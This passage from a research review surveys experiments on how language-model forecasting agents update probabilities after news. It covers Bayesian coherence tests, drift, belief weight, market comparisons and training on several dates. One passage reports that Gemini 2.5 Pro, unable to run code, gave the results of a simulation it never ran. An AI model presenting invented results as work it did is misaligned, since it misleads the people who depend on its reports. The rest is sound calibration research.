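In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used value of information to choose questions about the risk from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event happened and if it didn't.

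McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular questions about AI from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, provided 6.34% of the maximum value, while the best popular question provided 0.28%.

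These values all depend on what forecasters said they would believe later. In the table's rate-cut example, the agent said it would go to 70% after a high unemployment figure but goes to 55%. After a low figure, it goes to 30%, as it said it would. The value of the unemployment figure then depends on whether 70% or 55% was the accurate forecast.

| If unemployment is high | Expected Brier score without the figure | Expected Brier score with it | Value of the figure |
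|---|---|---|---|
| 70% is accurate, and the agent goes to 70% | 0.2400 | 0.2100 | 0.0300 |
| 70% is accurate, but the agent goes to 55% | 0.2400 | 0.2156 | 0.0244 |
| 55% is accurate, and the agent goes to 55% | 0.2325 | 0.2194 | 0.0131 |

In the second row, the figure is as informative as the March forecast implied, but the agent doesn't use all of the information. In the third row, the figure is less informative than the March forecast implied, and the agent is right to abandon that forecast. A company that used the March forecasts to decide how much to pay for early unemployment data would pay too much in either case, and more than twice as much if the 55% was accurate.

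Forecasters who instead underestimate how far they will move would overlook useful questions, because they would underrate the value of news that they turn out to find persuasive. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study moved further than they had predicted after encouraging replications.

Rankings of questions are more robust than the values. If forecasters moved half as far as they said on every question, each value calculated from their actual moves would be a quarter of the stated one, and the order would stay the same. The order can change if they exaggerate more on some questions than on others. People might, for example, promise a large revision after a dramatic event and then find reasons to discount it. Choosing the questions with the highest stated values would tend to select these exaggerated cases. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as questions begin to resolve in 2030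 to check whether forecasters update as they expected.

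## Laboratory tasks where the right update is known

In the laboratory, researchers can invent the evidence instead of waiting for X to happen. They can then work out how far that evidence should move a forecast, either because they designed the process that produced it or because they asked the model how strong such evidence would be.

### Updates compared with the model's own numbers

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of the evidence using the model's own probabilities. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words, which was the prior. In another run, they put one of the names into the text and measured the probability the model then gave to the remark "I prefer reading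 social observers", which was the likelihood. In a third run, they put the remark first and measured the probability of the name after it, which was the posterior. The runs were separate, so the model couldn't copy an earlier answer.

For two possible answers c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compared:

expected update = ln [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

observed update = ln [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

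Under Bayes' rule, the expected and observed updates are equal. Suppose the model assigns the remark three times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. The remark should then triple the odds on Austen, an expected update of ln 3, or 1.10. If the odds only double, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over the dataset. GPT-4o helped to write the dataset, which contains 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories.

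Imran and colleagues tested base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The table compares a small and a large model from each of five families. The gradient is the slope of the line that best predicts the observed update from the expected one.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
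| GPT-2 (0.14 and 1.6) | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia (0.21 and 12) | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 (1.7 and 10) | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 (1.2 and 8) | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3.1 and 15) | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models had higher coefficients. Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count.

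The gradient matters more than the coefficient for anyone relying on a conditional forecast. The agent in the rate-cut example made 48% of the move it had announced. If it did this on every question, it would have a perfect coefficient of 1 despite moving too little, but its gradient would be only 0.48.

Imran and colleagues don't know why every gradient was below 1, but gradients were lower when the models gave the evidence a low probability. Noise probably contributes, because errors in the expected updates lower the gradient. The gradient equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of actual updates to the spread of expected updates. For the largest Qwen model, that ratio was about 65%. Its updates were still too small by this measure, but less so than its gradient of 0.48 suggests.

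This comes close to testing whether a model updates as it said it would, because the model's own numbers determine what its later answer should be, and it gives that answer in a separate run. But the models never stated a forecast, so the researchers inferred their beliefs from the probability of particular words, which also depends on how natural a phrase sounds. The researchers also asked how likely the evidence was given the answer, while a conditional forecast gives the probability of the answer given the evidence. The tasks involved no real events, and the largest model had 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's forecasting agents.

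Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements in the same conversation and asked again. They also asked how likely those remaining measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the calculated and actual answers was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 33 to 50 points for the others. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra information. The models had to reply with a single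 letter, so these results only cover updating without written reasoning.

Such a mismatch doesn't show which number was wrong. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the calculated answers were more accurate than the models' actual answers for six of the seven models, which suggests the updates were at fault. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) often found the reverse in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Models did better on the task when they updated by a learned shortcut than when the researchers applied Bayes' rule exactly. They conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world inaccurately. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), models that saw a series of flips from a biased coin updated roughly as they should, and most of their errors came from poor starting beliefs.

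### One conversation or several

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether a model's forecasts are more consistent with each other when it makes them all in one conversation. The study used 30 sets of linked questions based on ForecastBench, ten for each of three consistency rules. Two of the rules match Paleka and colleagues' paraphrase and consequence checks, and the third requires the probabilities of a complete list of outcomes to add up to 100%.

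When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the models broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the linked questions in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B failed one of the 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also did much better.

The failure rates across conversations probably make the models look worse than they are, because Filbry and colleagues count any difference between two wordings as a failure. Run-to-run noise alone would produce many failures under that rule. By contrast, Paleka and colleagues ignored contradictions worth less than one cent in their tests.

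The difference between the two settings still matters for conditional forecasts. Suppose that in March a customer asks an agent for the chance of a rate cut if unemployment is high, and gets 70%. The customer then types "unemployment is high" in the same conversation and asks again. The agent can see its earlier answer and may repeat it. But the vendor will probably run the agent afresh in May, without the March conversation, and the agent could then answer 55% even though it passed the customer's test. Zhao and colleagues put learners and supposers in separate groups for the same reason.

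Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs between conversations. A vendor could store the 70% and show it to the agent in May, which would probably reduce the update gap. But the agent might then repeat a bad forecast that it would otherwise have corrected, and a small gap would no longer be evidence that it had judged the news the same way twice.

### How much reasoning helps

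Filbry and colleagues also tested updating in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which a model must identify a protein from experimental results. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so the right answer can be calculated exactly. In one small example, four proteins start out equally likely and an experiment returns a value of −1.47. Values for the protein Xylocorein centre on −0.78 and those for Nebulase on 0.94. Given the spread of each protein's values, this result is 29 times as likely if the protein is Xylocorein as if it is Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The right answer is therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein.

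Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3%. It favored the right protein, but its log-odds for Xylocorein over Nebulase moved by 0.59 when they should have moved by 3.37. With reasoning on, the model wrote out the calculation and answered 96.7%. Recent reasoning models stayed close to the right answers over all six experiments in a run.

A harder version of the task has no exact formula, so the solver has to simulate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but it couldn't run code and reported the results of a simulation it had never run. In one case, it assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 27%.

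These are large gains, but ProteinWorld supplies everything the model needs for the calculation. The researchers' other task, a game of 20 Questions about animals, is a little more like forecasting because the model isn't told how likely a "yes" to "Does it swim?" would be for each animal. The researchers took those probabilities from the model's own judgments and checked whether its beliefs followed from them. Reasoning helped too, though less than in ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models tested with reasoning, remained mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

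### Equal forecasts that rest on unequal evidence

Even a model that calculates well has to account for how much evidence its current forecast rests on. If we consider every bias of a coin equally likely before any tosses, then after k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Tosses so far | Forecast now | Forecast after two more tails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
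| 47 heads in 62 | 48/64 = 0.75 | 48/66 = 0.73 |

Both forecasters give a probability of 75%, but two tails should move one forecast by 15 points and the other by only 2. We can't distinguish the forecasters by their current forecasts, but we could by asking each what it would forecast if the next two tosses were tails, provided they answered correctly.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave a model some information about a coin, added m new tosses and asked for a forecast. By varying the share of heads in the old and new information, they estimated how strongly the final forecast depended on each:

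weight = m × (effect of the old information / effect of the new tosses)

Suppose an ideal observer has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more. The effects are 64/82 and 16/82, a ratio of 4, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

The models' weights depended heavily on how the prompt presented the tosses. When it listed all 64 results in order, the weights were equivalent to 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question. When it gave only the totals, which contain the same evidence about the coin, the weights ranged from 9 to 151. If a model's forecast is 50% after the 64 tosses and the next 16 include only four heads, the forecast should fall to 45%. With a weight of 9, it would fall to about 35%, and with a weight of 151, only to about 48%.

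The wording of the question also affected the update, even when the right answer was the same. Qwen3.5-397B treated a summary of 64 tosses as if it contained 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. New evidence usually moved the forecast about twice as far when the prompt gave totals instead of listing each toss.

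Larger models came no closer to the right weight, although Imran and colleagues found improvement with size, and in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, accumulated evidence better over several turns. These results may be compatible, because a high correlation doesn't require the right weight. A larger model might respond more reliably to the direction and relative strength of evidence while still misjudging how much evidence it already has.

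Writing the totals down largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they counted the old tosses, added the new ones and worked from the sum. They then weighted 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed in full or summarized, although they also followed their own totals when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list. Opus always reasons before it answers, so its result may depend on that reasoning.

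A forecaster reading news has no equivalent of a toss count to record. An agent like Murphy's also replaces what it has read with a summary, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the next piece of news could then move its forecast by a different amount than if it had kept the original articles. This error can go in either direction, so multiplying every update by a constant wouldn't fix it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model can predict the weight of its own beliefs, as a conditional forecast requires.

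### Drifting without any evidence

A forecast can also change without new evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for this with the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes in a forecast. They showed a model 50 coin flips and had it invent the next 25 or 100. Because invented flips contain no information about the coin, the chance of heads, averaged over many invented sequences, should be the same for the last invented flip as for the first.

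Most models passed with 25 invented flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. The researchers also used numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a third task, which used invented patient records linking a symptom to a disease. The researchers concluded that these models were not Bayesian. The models are now several generations old, and generating 100 random flips is an odd task for a system trained on ordinary text.

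Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a version of the test on multiple-choice questions by asking a model to answer the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in view. The average probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the options shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. On a test of common sense, the model's accuracy fell from 78% for a single direct answer to 50% when it answered repeatedly. Starting the list of previous answers with five from separate, ordinary runs removed most of the drift and restored accuracy.

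The same researchers also trained models to drift less. They had each model generate several possible continuations of its list of answers, averaged its probabilities at earlier and later points, and adjusted the model so that its earlier probabilities matched the later average. This greatly reduced drift in both models they tested, including on question sets not used in training.

The trained models weren't always better calibrated, however. The training teaches a model to keep its estimate when nothing has happened, but not how much to change it when something has.

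Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a remedy for that second problem. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights and then sees which one the user prefers. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers compared two versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the user's true choices and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because that assistant didn't yet know the user's preferences.

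The model trained on these imperfect recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the true choices. This is probably because the true choice often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, which makes it a noisy guide to what the evidence supports. When the model trained on the recommendations was wrong, it tended to favour the ideal assistant's second choice over its third.

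This matters for forecasting because developers can train a forecaster on what happened, which is like training on the user's true choices, but nobody has an ideal forecaster of world events whose updates a model could copy.

### Games with many rounds

Coin flips and flights involve only a few kinds of evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games in which a model must infer something hidden about its opponents. In the simplest game, both players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent is one of two types with known habits. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 30%, seeing an A should add ln(0.80/0.30), or 0.98, to the log-odds of the first type. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to find the player who doesn't know the secret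 word.

Sobotka and colleagues asked three open-weight models what they believed, and also estimated those beliefs from the models' activations. Early in a game, the activation-based estimates followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated beliefs did, but both followed it less well as the game went on. The coefficient for the activation-based estimates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the simplest game, and by the third turn of the other two. In the simplest game, the activation-based updates for Llama 3.1 70B were about the right size at first but later became too small.

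In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found what looks like the opposite error in the same model. They asked it 1,084 times what cards its opponent might hold in two-player poker, and compared its answers with a calculation that took the opponent's bets into account. The model's updates were three to six times too large and were almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It also gave very weak hands a probability of 17%, when the right figure was 66%.

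Updates can be too large and still look too small on a graph like Imran and colleagues'. If the model's updates vary three to six times as much as they should but have a correlation of only 0.06 with the right ones, the graph's gradient is between 0.18 and 0.36. On average, the model barely responds to stronger evidence, even though its individual forecasts vary widely. An average update gap near zero could hide the same behaviour, because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

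The decline over long games suggests that agents that follow a question for months in one growing conversation may decline too. Starting a new conversation for each update would avoid this, but would introduce the inconsistency across conversations that Filbry and colleagues found. The rate of decline may be quite different in real forecasting, because these games force a model to update after every move, while real news is often irrelevant to the question.

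### When nobody supplies the likelihood

A forecasting agent that reads about high unemployment has no table showing how likely that article would be if the bank were going to cut rates. Murphy's stricter design had a language model estimate such probabilities without seeing the current forecast, so that the forecast wouldn't influence the estimates. This design was less accurate than the ordinary agent.

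One difficulty is that news articles repeat each other. In the rate-cut example, a high unemployment figure should multiply the odds of a cut by 3.5, which takes the forecast from 40% to 70%. If an agent reads three articles about the same figure and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3.5 three times and ends at 97%. Murphy's design reduces the effect of each article by a constant factor, α:

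new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln [P(article | yes) / P(article | no)]

The right α depends on how much the articles overlap, which changes from one search to the next. It is 1/3 for three identical reports and 1 for three unrelated pieces of evidence.

Reasoning may therefore help less with news than it does in ProteinWorld. The arithmetic in the rate-cut example is trivial, and the hard part is judging how much one can infer about a central bank's intentions from an unemployment figure. A model can reason at length and still judge this differently in March and in May. The weaknesses that don't involve arithmetic, such as sensitivity to wording and inconsistency between conversations, seem more likely to carry over to news forecasting.

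Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem, because an agent can give a 70% chance of a rate cut if unemployment is high without estimating the probability of an article's exact words. But we can't tell from these experiments whether the agent would later update more or less than it had said it would, since the base models updated less than their own numbers implied and the poker player updated far too much.

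## What happens when real news arrives

Real news comes without a correct answer to compare an update with, so researchers have used substitutes: the shift in a crowd of human forecasters, the price on a prediction market, the model's own earlier forecast or the eventual outcome. None of these studies recorded a conditional forecast before the news arrived. In the rate-cut example, they would have measured the move from 40% to 55%, but not the 70% the agent had said it would move to.

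### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, compared models with the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question and a news headline. They treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

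Each model forecast twice, in separate runs. The first prompt contained only the question and the date it opened. The second added the headline and moved the date to the day of the news. The models rated the probability from 1 to 10. The researchers recorded whether the model's rating and the crowd's forecast each rose, fell or stayed the same, and counted how often the two matched.

The models were small. Three were reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek built on open Qwen and Llama models. The others were ordinary versions from the same families. The table shows how often each model's label matched the crowd's.

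| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Reasoning version, all headlines so far | Reasoning version, crowd's forecast in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% | 30% | 31% |

Picking a label at random would match the crowd 33% of the time, so even the best model barely beat chance. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's change and the crowd's was 15 to 16 points. Every model was further from the crowd after the headline than before it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are often too small or inconsistent.

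The design probably makes the models look worse than they are. The crowd's change covers everything that happened since the question opened, but the model received only one headline. Suppose the crowd's forecast of a rate cut rises from 40% in March to 65% in May, partly because of a weak jobs report in April. A model that receives only May's unemployment headline and correctly moves from 40% to 55% would appear to fall 10 points short. Giving the models all the earlier headlines should have reduced this problem, but the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often when they had them. The choice of headline is another weakness, because a comment may contain an argument and no news, and the headline most similar to it may have given the crowd no reason to move.

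The models' and the crowd's forecasts were also measured on different scales. The models could move only in steps of about 10 points, while the researchers converted the crowd's probability P to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P). This conversion leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 100% into 0.73. A rise from 80% to 95% in the crowd's probability then counts as about 5 points, so a model that made the same move would seem to overshoot.

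The paper also defines P as the crowd's probability for the correct outcome, but the model's number is its probability of "yes". If the researchers applied these definitions literally, a model that moved with the crowd would appear to move against it on every question whose answer was no. This could explain why several models did worse than chance.

The models did better when the researchers asked only whether a headline should raise, lower or not change the probability. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model then agreed with the crowd almost 49% of the time. In a revised version of the paper, also circulated as *Do language models update their forecasts with new information?*, the researchers take this as proof that the headlines contain usable evidence. The proof is weak because the two larger models usually answered "still" (no change), which is correct whenever the crowd's forecast didn't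 change. The researchers also suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short headline, but they didn't test this.

The last column of the table shows that telling the models the crowd's current forecast didn't help, even though a model could have matched the crowd's changes by copying that number both times. GPT-4.5 copied market forecasts almost exactly in Bastani and colleagues' data, so this failure seems specific to these small models. That is also a reason not to apply EvolveCast's other results to the agents that companies now sell.

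### Updates that anyone could predict

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, avoid the need for a human crowd by using the martingale property, which rules out predictable updates. He and colleagues test this by fitting a straight line to many questions:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior forecast + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, forecasts tend to move back towards the middle.

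Here is the calculation for four invented questions:

| Prior forecast | Later forecast | Update | Prior minus average prior | Product of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0.018 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 | +0.30 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.032, and the squares of the numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.032/0.20 = 0.16. The updates average zero, so you would find nothing wrong by checking the average revision. But anyone who knew the slope could predict that a forecast of 80% would rise by about 5 points.

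The researchers applied the score to forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

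With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and problem had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. These slopes are per step, so they can compound. At 0.037 per step, a forecast that started 30 points from the average would be 43 points from it after ten steps. Debate produced no significant slope on forecasting questions. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others.

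On forecasting questions, the combinations whose slopes were further from zero had worse Brier scores. Those with a slope near zero scored slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a slope of 0.04 scored worse. The researchers didn't find this link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

A positive slope can have causes other than stubbornness. If a model starts at 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its forecasts. But the slope is linked to worse accuracy, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. The use of GPT-4o as judge is a more serious problem. The prompt asked for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how persuasive a reader finds one-sided reasoning. Two people repeated the judge's task on about 20 problems each, and their estimates correlated with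 GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but one-sided reasoning may have persuaded them too.

More importantly for our question, the models received no news in these experiments. They reached stronger views by reasoning from what they already had, and He and colleagues leave responses to outside evidence for later work. Anyone who applies their score to an agent that runs afresh in March and in May will also have to account for noise, because a March forecast that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. If the agent's underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, this effect alone produces a slope of about −0.14. That is more than enough to hide slopes of the size found on forecasting questions.

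### Falling behind the market

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten larger models on 150 prediction markets from the exchange Kalshi. The models forecast each market at five points, from just after it opened to just before it closed, once with web search and once without. They never saw the market price.

The study measures skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive number means that the model beat the market, and −1 means that its Brier score was twice as high. These are the results with search for four of the models:

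| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

The numbers could have fallen even if the models' forecasts got better as news came in, because the market was improving at the same time. Claude's Brier score was 0.83 times the market's at the start and 1.83 times at the end. If Claude's score halved, for example, the market's must have fallen to less than a quarter of its starting value. So the market improved much more over time than the models did.

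We would expect this if the models moved too little in response to news, but other explanations are possible. Traders may have had information that a web search couldn't find. The last forecast came when 99% of a market's life had passed, less than a day before closing for a typical market, and a search restricted to earlier material could easily miss what traders had learned that day. Each forecast also came from a fresh run without access to the agent's earlier forecasts, so the study compares forecasts made at different times rather than an agent's revisions.

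The results for nearly certain markets are stronger evidence of caution. When the price was above 90% or below 10%, every model's Brier score was at least 1.69 times the market's. If the right probability in these markets was about 95%, Claude's result, the best, corresponds to a typical error of 18 points, such as a forecast of 77%. But on markets priced between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models beat the market.

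Comparing runs with and without search gives a better idea of how news affects forecasts. Search improved every model's overall score, and the gains were largest just before closing, so the models made good use of late news. But in politics, search made seven of the ten models worse. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market in that category without search, but its Brier score was 48% higher than the market's when it could search. It must have given some articles the wrong weight, though the scores don't show whether its forecasts moved too far or in the wrong direction. Each category had only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues report no margins of error, so any one model's result in a category may be partly luck.

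### Asking the model how strong the evidence is

An experiment by Murphy comes closest to comparing stated updates with real ones in an agent that reads news. It is the test mentioned earlier, in which the ordinary agent was more accurate than an explicit version of Bayes' rule. Both methods received the same sequence of search results. For the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical the results were of a yes and of a no, each from 0 to 10, and the program calculated

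step = ln [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite step. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give a step of ln(8.5/3.5), or 0.89. The best version multiplied each step by 0.35, so this step becomes 0.31 and raises a forecast from 40% to 48%.

Both methods started from the market price, or from 50% where there was no market. These starting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.136. With the same evidence, the best explicit version improved on that score only about two-fifths as much as the agent did. That version rated summaries of the search results, with notes on the earlier evidence. When Gemini rated the raw text without such notes, the best results came from multiplying its steps by 0.05, which means almost ignoring the evidence.

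Murphy also asked the model directly for the log-likelihood ratio, which is how far its log-odds should move. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, and forecasts based on them were less accurate than those based on the ratings. In the rate-cut example, the March forecasts imply an answer of 1.25 for a high unemployment figure. An inflated answer of 3 would raise the forecast from 40% to 93%, and an answer with the wrong sign, −1.25, would lower it to 16%. Murphy gives no figures for how often these errors happened or how large they were.

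The direct answer is an explicit judgment of how much the evidence should count, and the agent's own revision shows how much it did count, so the two are related much like a conditional forecast and a posterior forecast. But the model gave its judgment after reading the evidence rather than before, and Murphy compared the accuracy of the two methods, not the size of their updates. The main agent in the paper ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that rated the evidence. If the agent also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro in this test, some of the difference in accuracy may come from the model rather than the method.

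Still, the result is a reason for caution about making agents follow their stated updates. If it also holds for conditional forecasts, forcing the agent to return 70% in May would make its forecast worse.

### Training on several dates

Developers can also train an agent to forecast the same event as news accumulates. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALPHABET* with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. They used an archive of resolved Polymarket questions and dated news articles from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On each forecast date, the agent could search only articles already published, and its reward depended on the forecast's Brier score. Forecasting events on more than one date turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training examples.

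One version of the agent starts afresh on every date. Another keeps a notebook of its current belief, the evidence so far and the open questions, and carries it between dates.

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% |
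| Trained on several dates, without notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% |

These Brier scores look high because many of the questions have more than two possible answers and the score adds up the errors for all of them. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 more than two weeks before the event and by 0.017 in the last three days.

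The notebook didn't improve accuracy, though the difference between the last two rows is well within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards each date separately, so the agent gets no credit for notes that help it later. *Forecast-Dojo* tested 12 models and found that a notebook made research more efficient but didn't consistently improve forecasts. A notebook would be an obvious place to keep conditional forecasts, but neither study reports whether having one makes an agent's later forecasts more consistent with its earlier ones.

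A further experiment separated finding evidence from interpreting it. The researchers saved the articles that the agent had found before and after training, and gave both sets to models that couldn't search. Using the articles found after training instead of those found before improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one improved it by about 0.06 on the same articles. The trained model was already 0.035 better without any articles, so about 0.024 of its advantage came from making better use of what it read. This suggests that the untrained model had been misjudging the strength of news, and that training on outcomes partly corrected the error.

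A common step in this kind of training can distort a model's probabilities. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual method also divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. For forecasts around 70%, Brier scores vary about 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread gives too little weight to the cases where it doesn't happen. By the researchers' formula, this would pull a correct forecast of 70% towards about 84%.

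In tests of the method, forecasts did become too extreme, although the model picked the right answer about as often as before. The AlphaBet agents in the table were trained without this step. A forecaster trained with it might move too far after news. But it might also make its conditional forecasts too extreme, and if it exaggerated both equally, no update gap would appear.

### Too little or too much

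For models that were near the frontier when tested, there is better evidence of excessive caution than of the opposite error. The *TimeSeek* results on nearly certain markets support this, and so does *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which looked at outcomes that did happen and compared market prices with the forecasts of models that had read news and seen market data. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were cautious but stayed fairly close to the market, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to avoid very high probabilities. But a forecast of 77% when the market is at 95% doesn't prove that a model under-reacted to what it read, because it may not have found the decisive article.

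The clearest measurement of over-reaction comes from artificial data. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B forecast series of numbers after seeing 40 past values, and its revisions predicted its errors. After it raised a forecast, the true value tended to fall below the new one, so the revision had been too large. This happened in all six types of series, most strongly where a change in one period faded quickly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used similar series and found that the forecasts of large models were mostly rational, while smaller models expected recent changes to last too long, as people do. This over-reaction may therefore disappear in stronger models.

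News articles can mislead a model in ways that a series of numbers can't. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, and attributed the failures partly to rumours and too much attention to the latest reports. *The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) includes a prompt warning models that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Larger models may be just as vulnerable, since GPT-5.2 did worse on politics when it could search.

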